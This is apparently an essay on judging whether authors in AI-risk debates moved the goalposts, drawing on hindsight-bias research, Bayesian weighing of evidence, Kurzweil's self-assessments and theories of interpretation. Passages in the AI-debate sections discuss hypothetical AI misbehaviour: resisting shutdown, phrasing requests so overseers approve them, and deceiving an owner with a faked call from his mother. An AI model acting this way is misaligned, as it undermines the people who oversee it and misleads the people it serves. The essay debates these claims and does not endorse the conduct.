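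The timing fits, and so does the remark about existing work, since the transformer, the design behind these models, dates from 2017. But large language models are deep neural networks, so it is odd to count them as "beyond deep learning". On a strict reading, the rise of ChatGPT showed that deep learning had much further to go than Brooks expected. He could reply that the transformer was a big enough advance to count as a new thing, and that the public treated it as one. Either way, his interpretation turns a doubtful prediction into a success. Brooks can read his own words as generously as the people he criticises read theirs, but readers can easily spot it because his table still contains the words "beyond deep learning".

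### Who admitted a mistake?

| Case | Is the original wording easy to find? | Who was wrong, according to the later account? | Effect on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on paperclips | Yes for the March 2003 message; he believes an earlier one is missing | Readers and people who retold the story | Mostly helps |
| Turner on optimal policies | Yes; he added his correction to the old exchange and updated the paper | Turner | Mostly costs |
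| Christiano on takeover | Yes | Nobody | Makes little difference |
| Brooks on the "next big thing" | Yes; he reprints it every year | Brooks, about his guess of the year before | Helps |

A writer can keep the original text in view and still judge it leniently. Brooks keeps his in view better than anyone else here, but he graded himself generously. The wiki's editors changed its wording in Yudkowsky's favour, but they left a public record of every change, which shows that the wiki once stated "the originally intended lesson" as fact.

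Yudkowsky and Turner also differ in what they would lose if readers didn't believe them. If readers rejected Yudkowsky's account of the paperclips, he would be left with a famous example whose lesson he considers false. If they rejected Turner's self-criticism, they would go on citing his paper as important evidence about the danger of AI, and his reputation might even benefit. That makes Turner's sincerity easier to believe. But his regret about the theorem's application to real machines doesn't make the theorem false, and critics who quote him still have to show separately that trained machines won't seek power.

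## When does a restatement count as moving the goalposts?

People often say that someone has moved the goalposts when all they can show is that the person's current view differs from an old text. The charge needs more than that. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The author committed themselves to a claim.
2. Evidence arrived against that claim.
3. The author now defends a weaker or different claim.
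4. The author doesn't say that the claim has changed.

The fourth condition makes the move objectionable, since anyone who learns from evidence will sometimes meet the first three. An author who has forgotten the original claim can move the goalposts in good faith, and readers will still give them more credit than the record supports.

An acknowledgement of a changed view can be very short. A reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* wrote that "we updated our beliefs between ~2007 and ~2023", and chose "we" partly to calm the defensive reactions in the comments. According to the reviewer, people in 2007 thought they could not safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, and by 2023 they had learned that a language model could do it.

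### Four moves that look similar

Suppose an engineer reports that an old bridge is unsafe for heavy traffic, including buses, and buses then cross it for a year without trouble. If the engineer now says the warning was only about forty-tonne lorries, that restatement meets all four conditions for moving the goalposts. With small changes to the example, it would no longer count.

| Move | What the engineer does | How it differs |
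|---|---|---|
| Clarifying an ambiguous text | The report never mentioned buses, and the engineer explains that "heavy traffic" meant forty-tonne lorries | The buses didn't test the original claim |
| Openly changing one's mind | The engineer admits to having been wrong about buses and now warns only about lorries | The engineer announces the change |
| Dropping a premise that was never needed | The report gave two reasons, each sufficient: rusted steel and sinking foundations. Inspectors find no rust, so the engineer relies on the foundations | The conclusion stays the same and still has enough support |
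| Motte and bailey | The engineer tells newspapers that the next bus could bring the bridge down, tells a sceptical council only that old bridges need inspecting, then goes back to the newspapers | The engineer keeps using both claims, and no new evidence has to arrive |

The dispute over sudden AI progress was largely about whether a premise of the third kind was needed. The last pattern is the motte-and-bailey, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named and described in 2005. A motte is a mound with a tower on top, easy to defend but unpleasant to live in. The bailey is the land around it, where people want to live but can't hold off an attack. Someone who argues this way makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a modest one (the motte) when criticized, and returns to the bold claim once the criticism stops.

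### Revisions that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists are often right to keep a theory after it seems to fail, depending on how they revise it. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. If Le Verrier had blamed an influence that nobody could ever detect, he would have protected Newton's laws without making a prediction anyone could test. Lakatos called the first kind of revision progressive and the second degenerating.

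A progressive revision can still be wrong. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, but the revision was progressive because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

An author can also openly change a claim and still choose a version that is very hard to test. For example, in an online discussion in December 2023, Barnett recalled that Yudkowsky had expected AIs' resistance to their off switches to be a problem that needed solving by the time an AI had situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and what people are doing with it. Barnett thought that the models of the day were getting close to this and saw no sign of them resisting shutdown. Another commenter defended the old argument but admitted having wrongly expected, as Yudkowsky had, that AIs would plan in pursuit of goals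 before they became aware of their situation. The commenter now expected the trouble to start when an AI had "enough" goal-directed planning, "enough" strategic awareness and strong "enough" capabilities.

This isn't goalpost-moving, because the commenter explained what had changed. But the commenter didn't say how much of any of the three an AI needs, so anyone can always claim that an AI that accepts shutdown doesn't have enough yet. Barnett replied that the old argument was now correct only to the extent that it was "trivial and irrelevant".

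The commenter's revised view added a prediction. If engineers train an AI assistant always to ask permission, a sufficiently persuasive one will learn to phrase its requests in whatever way gets them approved. In the early stages, though, nobody could distinguish this from an assistant whose plans were getting better. "It'll just look like the numbers going up," the commenter wrote. People might therefore be able to check the prediction only when the assistant was already very powerful.

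### The burning building as a bailey

One commenter under Barnett's 2023 post said that GPT-4 was "pretty good" at judging outcomes, but that a powerful AI would need to meet a much higher standard. Another said this made sense but suspected "some motte and bailey going on". This second commenter wrote that the defensible claim was about superhuman machines, yet MIRI had illustrated it with a machine that might not understand what you meant when you asked it to get your mother out of a burning building.

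One commenter replied that a more capable AI might realise it could keep you happy just by telling you your mother was fine and simulating a phone call from her. That failure differs from the one in the parable, where the Outcome Pump kills the mother because the wish left something out. This AI instead exploits the fact that its owner is easy to fool. Another commenter thought MIRI had just been looking for approachable examples. This commenter added that MIRI should now revise its view if it had ever thought something as good as ChatGPT would be hard to build, but didn't believe MIRI had ever thought that being as good as ChatGPT was clearly sufficient.

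The label fits Yudkowsky poorly. Shackel's pattern requires someone to return to the bold claim once critics stop pressing, and in his 2024 note Yudkowsky tells new readers of the parable not to take it that way. The label would fit someone who still told the story as a warning about literal-minded machines but retreated to a claim about superintelligence when a listener mentioned chatbots. Without that kind of switching, someone who illustrates a difficult thesis with an easy example has only chosen a poor example.

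### A robot that doesn't break the vase

In the same discussion of December 2023, Barnett tried to set a standard before anyone could change it. He started from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which is about how a robot might work out what people want from how they have left a room. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) in Berkeley, explained the idea in two blog posts, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019).

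The blog post Barnett quoted said it is easy to get a robot's reward wrong by forgetting the many things that should stay as they are. It explicitly excluded the separate problem of how a robot behaves in conditions unlike its training.

Barnett asked readers to suppose somebody builds an intelligent household robot between 2024 and 2029. It cleans a room as its user intends, in a reasonable time and without breaking vases, respects basic moral norms, and lets people shut it down whenever they want. He thought such a robot would solve a substantial part of the problem as the 2019 post described it, and that people should then say openly that their views had changed. He predicted that many people on LessWrong, perhaps most, would instead reply that this had never been the hard part. He wrote that some versions of that reply can "border on gaslighting".

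Barnett was right to describe the test in advance, since nobody can accuse him of picking it to suit the result. But his prediction is about a community. If one person said in 2019 that this was the problem and another says in 2029 that it never was, neither has moved the goalposts.

Barnett anticipated this and asked whether people who disagreed with Shah had said so at the time. Some had. One participant quoted a comment on a 2018 post by Alex Turner, who had proposed a way to stop robots from breaking vases. The commenter wrote that the approach might help with housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping somewhere short of superintelligence, and that a large literature of such methods might even make the safety problem worse. The participant also pointed to a 2019 list of about 30 main sources of AI risk, where this problem was part of one entry. Barnett counted it in two entries,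 one of them third on the list. A colleague from Shah's lab recalled caring more about inner alignment and cited a 2020 post based on a 2018 conversation with Shah.

The 2018 comment is good evidence that at least one person didn't see the household robot as the test. Barnett accepted it only as weak evidence, because asking for methods that work on a superintelligence is different from predicting that the household robot will be easy to align. He remembered many people saying that current methods wouldn't scale, and far fewer saying that machines of roughly human ability would be easy to align.

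Bayes' rule shows why he was right to insist on this. When the robot arrives, a person who thinks alignment is probably hard should revise the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the robot if alignment is hard) / (chance of the robot if alignment is easy).

Here "alignment" means aligning a superintelligence. Two hypothetical people are each 90% sure that this is hard, which is odds of 9 to 1. The other figures are invented.

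| What the person expected in 2019 | Chance of the robot if alignment is hard | Chance if it is easy | Belief that alignment is hard, after the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot will come either way | 90% | 95% | 89.5% |
| The robot is much likelier if alignment is easy | 30% | 80% | 77% |

Only the first person can reasonably dismiss the robot. Someone who says in 2029 that the robot was never the test is claiming to have held the first person's view all along. An old comment that a method won't scale doesn't prove this, because the second person could have written it too.

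Shah replied in the discussion that when he joined the field in late 2017, he had thought of the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI, a view he now called "clearly wrong". He suspected that he had kept worrying about misspecified values until about mid-2019. By his own account, the February 2019 post probably expressed a worry that he held at the time and later gave up, which is an open change of mind. He also warned against relying too heavily on papers and posts written for machine-learning researchers, because reviewers could reject work whose stated motive was the safety of very advanced AI.

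Shah added that he had never mostly agreed with LessWrong. He wrote a series of posts in late 2018 mainly because he thought people there were too attached to building a utility function. His vase example is therefore poor evidence of what MIRI thought, but it suggests that a well-informed reader in 2018 saw the community as preoccupied with specification.

Paul Christiano also answered, with claims that critics could check. He said his writing from 2014 to 2020 repeatedly predicted that AIs would be good at judging what people would rate highly long before they were dangerous. He also said he had mistakenly expected reinforcement learning over long tasks to matter more than it had by 2023. He reported that in autumn 2018 he had put a 7.5% chance on AI trained over short tasks transforming the world by 2028, and he invited readers to find quotations that contradicted him. Barnett agreed that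 Christiano's past views looked better than most, and admitted that he had generalized fairly broadly about alignment researchers.

### Three questions with checkable answers

Whether somebody moved the goalposts depends partly on what they used to think, which nobody else can see. Three questions get closer to things that people can look up:

- Does the later claim appear in a text that predates the evidence?
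- Would the author have conceded the point if someone had asked at the time?
- Does the author now name an observation that would count against the view?

The first question needs care because the old text must contain the same claim, not just a related one. The second is about what the writer would have said if a critic had asked, and sometimes a critic did ask. In 2011, Karnofsky assumed there would be a function for understanding what a user wants, and Yudkowsky replied the next year that nobody had explained how it would work.

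Authors can also describe what they would have said, and some of these descriptions are easier to check than others. Someone who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on the broom example wrote that MIRI would probably have used it even if neural networks could already fill buckets in 2016, because it is a simple, well-known story that makes abstract ideas like utility functions and off switches easier to picture. The same person said that older kinds of AI could already fill buckets by then. If that is true, filling a bucket can't have been the test. Another commenter replied that the example was about directing a *general* AI, which MIRI had said nobody knew how to do safely even for small tasks, and that GPT-4 was roughly such an AI. The objection is fair, because Soares's talk is about smarter-than-human machines, not buckets.

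Turner gave a good reason for asking the third question. He didn't mind that nobody can yet test a theory's most extreme prediction, such as extinction, but found it highly suspicious if the theory makes no other testable predictions. A reply from MIRI's side named a testable prediction that had failed. MIRI had once thought that advanced AI was unlikely to come from more computing power without deep new insights into intelligence. The reply added that MIRI had since claimed to know little about the order in which advances would come, which is candid but leaves critics with less to test.

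Vojta Kovarik, who broadly sided with MIRI, said he would revise his view if developers could make language models impossible to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules) without extra filters on their inputs and outputs.

MIRI's side made at least three separate claims in the dispute over values, and the answers differ.

| Later claim | In an earlier text? | Conceded if asked then? | Names an observation against it? |
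|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would know what people value | Yes, by 2013 at the latest | Almost certainly | No; it is about machines that didn't exist in 2023 |
| A function as good as ordinary human judgement isn't enough | Partly | Probably | Yes, loosely, by Soares |
| Such a function was never an important part of the problem | No; the texts of 2015 to 2017 treat specifying values as a main task | Doubtful, given Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky | No |

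The charge of moving the goalposts fails for the first claim. It comes closest to succeeding for the third, which Bensinger made in 2023, but he may have meant only that MIRI always cared more about aiming a machine at a goal.

The second claim is harder to judge. One commenter argued that Coherent Extrapolated Volition had always implied a standard above ordinary judgement. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence, or copy researchers' minds onto computers, than build an AI from scratch. He asked why those people would be safe when they wouldn't have superhuman moral judgement either. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky probably saw this as the least bad option, and that a good neighbour wouldn't necessarily make a good "god-emperor". This is a sensible answer, but the commenter is conceding that the required standard is uncertain, which makes the standard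 easy to raise later.

### Soares's prediction

Soares made a prediction that critics could test. If a model trained only on text from before 1990 were asked what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect it to propose anything like Coherent Extrapolated Volition or Christiano's idea of consulting a hypothetical person who thinks the matter over in isolation. He would also allow later training data, as long as someone removed everything written by the broad community around LessWrong.

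The cut-off matters because a model trained on recent text could repeat Yudkowsky's answer. Soares had in mind the ability to identify what is worth optimising for. He explained that people come up with such indirect proposals after they notice how hard it is to name the right goal directly. If an AI reached that argument without following anyone who had made it before, he would count this as at least some evidence of that ability.

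A success would be more informative than a failure, because far less digital text survives from before 1990 and a model trained on it might fail just because it was weak in general. The judges would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as "something like" Yudkowsky's proposal, or the two sides could argue about the result just as they argue about the parable.

Soares did take a risk here, but it was limited because the test doesn't cover what he considered most of the problem, which is aiming a machine at a chosen target. A model that passed would weaken his case that such systems can't specify good goals, but he could still believe that nobody knows how to make a machine pursue those goals.

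## How reliable is an author's memory of a past view?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict human judgements about the rescue, he would have said yes. Nobody else can check this directly, but since the 1970s psychologists have compared people's memories of their past views with what the same people wrote down at the time. When people misremember, they tend to recall their old views as closer to their current ones than they were.

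### Remembering a forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied students' forecasts of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes per trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or agreeing to a joint space programme with the Soviet Union. Some time after each visit, the researchers asked the students, without warning, to recall the probabilities they had given. Students who couldn't remember a figure had to give the one they would have given at the time. Finally, the students said which outcomes they believed had happened.

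For events that they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. For events that they believed hadn't happened, only 57% erred in the expected direction, toward lower probabilities, which is little better than chance. The results are therefore clear only for events that the students believed had happened, although Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward And Forward*, simply call them clear.

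Fischhoff and Beyth fitted straight lines to the students' typical answers, which give a rough idea of the size of the error:

| Probability given before the visit | Typical memory if the student believed it happened | Typical memory if the student believed it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
| 70% | 80% | 51% |

Fischhoff and Beyth found that students who had thought an event very unlikely, and then saw it happen, typically remembered having thought it more likely than not. The students believed that a tenth of the outcomes they had given no chance at all had come about, but such surprises almost disappeared from their remembered forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that when people recall a past view, they start from what they think now and adjust too little for what they didn't know then.

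The error was more common after a longer gap. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students made it after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. With groups this small, the difference could just barely be due to chance.

The researchers asked students who had missed the first questionnaire what they *would* have said before the visit, and their answers leaned the same way. In his statement about 2007, Yudkowsky is likewise working out how he would have answered a question that nobody asked him.

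Later research has confirmed hindsight bias but suggests that it is usually modest. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. In 2021 Chen and colleagues found the bias again when they repeated a related experiment of Fischhoff's, in which people who know what happened try to answer as if they didn't.

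In MIRI's case, a fairly weak machine learned to answer moral questions sensibly, and hindsight bias would lead MIRI's writers to remember expecting this more strongly than they did. The bias needn't involve dishonesty, and the students had nothing to gain from it.

### Forgetting a change of mind

An author's old opinion is harder to establish than a probability. In an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), high school students gave their opinions on several social issues, including busing children to different schools for racial integration. A couple of weeks later, according to *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students discussed busing in small groups whose members all agreed, except for one person in each group who worked for the researchers and argued strongly for the opposite view. Many students moved towards that view. When the researchers asked what they had originally thought,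 the students' answers were closer to their new opinions than to their old ones (recounted in Wolfe and Williams, 2018, *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*).

People whose opinions change can misremember their old ones within a week. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views. Those who felt they had freely chosen to write the essays tended to shift toward the position they had argued. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had believed a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Students in a comparison group, whose views hadn't shifted, remembered them accurately.

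Wolfe and Williams tested beliefs about facts in a similar way. They recruited 128 students, of whom 72 believed spanking was an effective way to discipline a child and 56 did not. Seven to eleven weeks after stating their beliefs, the students read an article of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. Those who read an article against their own view were more likely to change it, and their memories of the original belief shifted towards the new one. This did not depend on how carefully they read the article or how well they understood it.

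The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct old opinions in two steps. They start with what they think now, then ask whether they are likely to have changed. Someone who assumes that their views are stable will report their current view as their past one. An author who takes pride in having been consistent since 1996 would therefore be a poor witness to small changes of mind, even if most of the consistency is real.

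### From students to authors

Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because few of their students had children, so most would not feel strongly about it or know the research. The writers in this dispute, by contrast, had spent years on their subject and written hundreds of pages about it. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, pointed out that how much present cues influence people's judgements presumably depends on how easily they can recall their original attitude and the information behind it. An author who has defended a thesis for a decade can probably recall both much better than a student who once answered a survey question.

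Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the Nixon study to professional analysts and observed that they "rarely appear--or allow themselves to appear--very surprised" by events they are following. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s, later asked some of them to recall what they had predicted. They too remembered giving higher odds to what happened than they had.

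Tetlock also asked experts about forecasts that had failed. Some answered that they had almost been right. Those who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union, for example, could point out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said that they had only got the timing wrong, that something unforeseeable had intervened, or that theirs had been the safer mistake. Any of these may be true in a particular case, but the experts used them much more readily to excuse their failures than to question their successes. An expert who says the timing was wrong still admits what the forecast was, whereas an author who gives a gloss on an old text needs no excuse, because on that author's account nothing failed.

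Authors can also reread what they wrote, as Soares did when he checked his memory against the abstract of his paper. Looking at their old questionnaires would have prevented the students' error, because "30%" can mean only one thing. But "no easy task" can mean several things, and an author who rereads it in 2023 may take it in the sense that fits what they think now, which may not be what they meant when they wrote it.

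Rereading an old essay can change the author's current opinion. Hart, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs*, found that reminding people of an earlier belief moderated the belief they reported after reading an argument against it. An author who rereads the essay before describing their current view may come to agree with it more, and then truthfully report that little has changed.

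### Ray Kurzweil marks his own predictions

Ray Kurzweil's review of his own predictions is a good test of how an author judges a past view with the original text to hand. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains a chapter of predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil divided them into 147 separate predictions and printed each one above his verdict. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and put his success rate at 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which he divided the same predictions into 108 and passed 102 of them.

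Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an outside assessment and published it in January 2013. Nine volunteers made 531 judgements on 172 statements from Kurzweil's book, each working through them in a random order. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, they found 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A second group of volunteers, who could choose which statements to judge, rated only 30% true or weakly true.

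Kurzweil scored himself 44 points higher than the nine volunteers did, and deadlines explain little of the gap. He argued that a prediction that comes true a few years late is still essentially correct. He also made a film in which a computer fails a test of human conversation in 2029, when he had bet that one would pass, and then passes in 2033. But without his 12 "essentially correct" predictions, he would still have scored 78%. The volunteers were lenient about dates too, since Armstrong told them to accept anything that had come true by 2011.

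Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions depended heavily on what he took the words to mean. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted music players clipped to sleeves and phones carried in pockets. For his prediction that most people would mainly use portable computers, he cited laptop sales. For his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, he included cameras and music players. Either meaning of "portable computer" is defensible, but he used whichever one made the prediction come true.

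Armstrong had earlier marked ten randomly chosen predictions himself, in *Kurzweil's predictions*. A commenter called satt then marked the same ten more strictly. On three of the ten, their marks compare with Kurzweil's own as follows:

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Armstrong | satt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing as computer parts communicate wirelessly | Correct | Weakly true | False |
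| People create most text by dictating to software that beats human transcribers | Partially correct | False | False |
| Spoken interfaces are ubiquitous, often with animated characters | Partially correct | Weakly true | False |

Kurzweil hardly disputed the facts. He knew that cables were still common and that people still typed most of their text, but he replied that he had never said cables would be gone by then.

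Armstrong thought five of the ten predictions were at least partly true, while satt put the figure at 10–20%. satt attributed most of this difference to using a stricter rule, which required every part of a prediction to be roughly right. Two outsiders with nothing at stake differed by 30 to 40 points, mainly because they read and marked the same sentences differently. That is nearly as large as the gap between Kurzweil and the nine volunteers, so differences of interpretation could explain most of that gap too. Nobody has measured how much of it they explain, partly because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text differently. Some of the gap may also come from volunteers not knowing about the latest gadgets, as one commenter suggested, or from Kurzweil overestimating how widely people used them.

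Armstrong found that Kurzweil resolved nearly every unclear phrase in his predictions in his own favour. If Kurzweil had merely read the predictions differently, some of his readings should have counted against him. Armstrong concluded that there was no way to tell whether Kurzweil was twisting the predictions, was suffering from hindsight bias, or had meant something other than what he wrote.

The volunteers' score also depends on the instructions they were given. Armstrong, who published the instructions in a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, told them to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected. So 42% is a score for the plain text, and a more generous rule would have raised it. A commenter suggested a fairer test, in which some judges rate a prediction that a technology will be ubiquitous and others rate a prediction that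 it won't be. If the two groups' approval rates add up to more than 100%, the judges are too lenient.

Grading oneself generously makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Dan Luu, who scored a different list of Kurzweil's predictions at 7%, noticed that poor forecasters seldom examine their past errors seriously. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong reported that a new set of assessors judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 strongly wrong. Kurzweil had also made those predictions in 1999, so his 2010 self-assessment can't have caused the errors, but it gave him little reason to expect them.

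### How much a gloss should change the odds

An author's account is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(gloss if meant) / P(gloss if not meant).

The prior odds are how likely it seems, from the text and its date, that the author intended the claimed meaning. The fraction compares how often authors would claim that meaning if they had intended it with how often they would claim it if they hadn't.

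An author's later explanation of a text is much weaker evidence of what it meant than a passage from the time that makes the same point. Authors who hadn't meant something would often say they had if critics challenged them, some to save face and others because they misremember. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of them would say so, compared with 95% of authors who had meant it. The explanation then multiplies the odds that the author meant it by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. Suppose also that half of the authors who meant it would have written it down at the time, but only 5% of the others would have. Finding such a passage then multiplies the odds by 10.

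| Evidence | Chance if the author meant it | Chance if not | Odds multiply by | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later gloss | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 61% |
| A dated passage making the same point | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% |
| A complete search that finds no such passage | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 34% |

An author's later account of what a text meant is weak evidence because critics would expect to hear it whether or not it was true. It can favor one reading of an ambiguous text, but it adds little support to a reading that the text makes unlikely. If the wording suggests only a 10% chance that the author meant something, the author's later claim to have meant it raises this to 15%. An author's refusal to make that claim would be more informative, lowering the 10% to about 1.4%.

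A dated passage is evidence only for the claim it contains. In an old exchange with Shane Legg, Yudkowsky described a highly intelligent machine with accurate models of human morality. This is strong evidence of what he expected from superintelligence, but it adds little to his case about what weaker machines would understand. Yudkowsky also believes he wrote an early paperclip message that nobody has found. The failed search is weaker evidence against his memory if the archive is incomplete.

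### Admissions

People have less reason to invent a statement that harms their own interests. Suppose 20% of authors who had made a serious mistake would admit it publicly, while only 1% of those who hadn't would say they had. An admission then multiplies the odds that the author was mistaken by 20. Most authors in this example never admit anything, but that doesn't weaken the evidence from an admission, because false admissions are rare. So Turner's criticism of his own defence of optimal policies deserves more trust than an equally confident statement that his readers had misunderstood him.

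An author's admission of a mistake is more credible only if it actually hurts their reputation. An author may win praise for candour by confessing to something trivial, or confess to a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one. Yudkowsky's admission that he hadn't expected GPT-4 is probably true, because it makes him look like a worse forecaster and hindsight bias would have led him to remember expecting it. But the admission also helps explain why his essays lacked the distinction he later drew, so it hurts him less than it seems to.

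Even an admission that goes against an author's interest can be wrong. On Ross's theory, people who believe they have changed a great deal may remember their old views as more different from their present ones than they were. An author's account of errors they have since rejected therefore also needs to be checked against the old texts.

### When colleagues agree

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all remembered that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. If their memories were independent, and each multiplied the odds that this was true by 1.6, together they would multiply those odds by about 4. But the second and third accounts add that much only if those two colleagues would have been less likely to agree with the first account if it were wrong.

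They had worked together for years, read each other's explanations and shared an interest in the answer. Suppose that once Yudkowsky has spoken, each colleague would agree 97% of the time if he is right and 85% of the time if he is wrong. Each then multiplies the odds by only 1.14, and all three together by about 2. If they would agree equally often in both cases, the second and third add nothing. (These figures are illustrative too.)

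In Goethals and Reckman's study, several students heard the same persuasive speaker, changed their minds in the same direction and misremembered their old opinions in the same way. They could have sincerely vouched for each other's mistaken memories. A private email from 2008 in which a MIRI employee described what colleagues thought would be better evidence than any number of such recollections from 2023, particularly if the employee had since fallen out with them.

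## What do theories of interpretation and courts say about an author's later account?

Even if Yudkowsky remembered 2007 perfectly, his memory could establish only what he had in mind when he wrote the parable, not what his words meant or what his readers could fairly have taken from them. People in this dispute often answer one of these three questions when asked another.

Suppose a manager emails her staff that the office will be closed on Monday. She meant Tuesday, the day of the town's annual festival, but typed the wrong day.

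- What did she have in mind? Tuesday.
- What does the email say? Monday.
- What could her staff reasonably take from it? Tuesday, if they know about the festival. A new employee would stay at home on Monday.

Some philosophers and literary critics look for a text's meaning in what its author had in mind, others in its words, and others in how its audience understood it. Yudkowsky appealed to what he had in mind when he described the answer he would have given in 2007. Barnett appealed to the words when he said that he was responding to what was written. The reviewer appealed to the audience by pointing to all the literate people who had supposedly misread the essays.

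### What the author willed

The literary critic E. D. Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that a text means what its author willed it to mean. Because the same words can mean many things, he thought, readers who ignore the author have no principled way to call one interpretation more correct than another.

Hirsch added that authors can mean only what their words can convey to other people. "Monday" can't convey Tuesday in ordinary English, so the manager failed to say what she meant. Because of views like this, Holloway (2025) classes Hirsch as a modest intentionalist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* distinguishes three versions of intentionalism. On the absolute version, the email means Tuesday, because the manager meant Tuesday. On the extreme version, it means nothing, because her intention doesn't match anything the words can mean. On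 the moderate version, it means Monday, because convention determines the meaning when the intention doesn't fit the words.

Under the absolute version, an author cannot misspeak. Hirsch avoids that problem by letting convention limit what an author can mean, but critics can reply that convention then determines much of the meaning he attributed to the author's will. Readers also cannot observe that will directly and usually have to infer it from the text.

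Hirsch's theory gives authors limited power over their old texts. He separated a text's meaning from its significance, which is how the meaning relates to something else, such as later events. GPT-4 could change the parable's significance for Yudkowsky without changing what he meant in 2007. His 2024 account is therefore evidence of what he meant in 2007, but it could be wrong.

Hirsch also allowed a text to mean things its author never considered, if they belong to the type of thing the author meant. A landlord who bans "dogs, cats and other pets" has banned ferrets, even if he has never thought about them. If a tenant had asked, he would have said "obviously". But he would have said the same if asked whether the rent was due every month, and the rule about pets doesn't mean that. An author's answer to such a question shows what the author believed, which may not be part of what the text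 means. Yudkowsky says he would have been just as sure in 2007 that a superintelligence could predict human judgements. But the parable is about how much a wish has to contain, and whether a machine could predict its owner's judgements is a different matter. His answer therefore seems to show what he believed rather than what the parable means.

### The words without the author

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) took nearly the opposite view in *The Intentional Fallacy*, arguing that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. They reasoned that if a poet succeeded, the poem shows what he intended, so a critic has to look outside it only for evidence of an intention that never got into the poem.

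One of Wimsatt and Beardsley's examples is close to Yudkowsky's note. T. S. Eliot published his poem *The Waste Land* with long notes explaining its allusions. According to Literariness' *Key Theories of Wimsatt and Beardsley* (2018), they thought critics should examine the notes as strictly as the poem, and that a note can't supply an allusion whose force the reader doesn't feel in the lines. They also imagined a critic writing to ask Eliot whether he had John Donne in mind when he mentioned mermaids in another poem. They said Eliot's reply would have nothing to do with that poem.

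An obvious objection is that nobody can read a text in isolation. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends that the poor sell their children as food, and a reader who knew nothing about Swift or his times might think he was serious. Wimsatt and Beardsley partly answered this by letting critics use public facts about language and culture, and even the special meanings that an author's circle gives to words. Readers of LessWrong need to know such meanings, because its writers have a large vocabulary of their own.

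Wimsatt and Beardsley were also writing about poetry. They said practical messages are different because they succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. The parable is a story, but Yudkowsky wrote it to make an argument, so critics can't simply use a theory of poetry to justify ignoring his intentions.

About twenty years later, Wimsatt wrote that he and Beardsley had always meant their thesis to cover the interpretation of texts as well as their evaluation, and that they should have worded their best-known sentence differently. His account passes the test he recommended for Eliot's notes, because a reader can find the wider thesis in the 1946 essay without taking his word for it. The essay's examples from Eliot are mostly about what the lines refer to, not how good they are.

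The French critic Roland Barthes went further in *The Death of the Author* (1967). He described a text as a tissue of quotations from a whole culture, which come together only in the reader. He argued that giving a text an author imposes a final meaning on it and stops the reading there. His theory therefore doesn't quite support the reader who invoked his title against Yudkowsky's note. That reader thought the note got the parable wrong, which assumes the kind of final meaning Barthes rejected. Barthes's view also makes it hard to accuse anyone of moving the goalposts, because a text with no settled meaning never committed its author to a claim.

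### An informed reader's best guess

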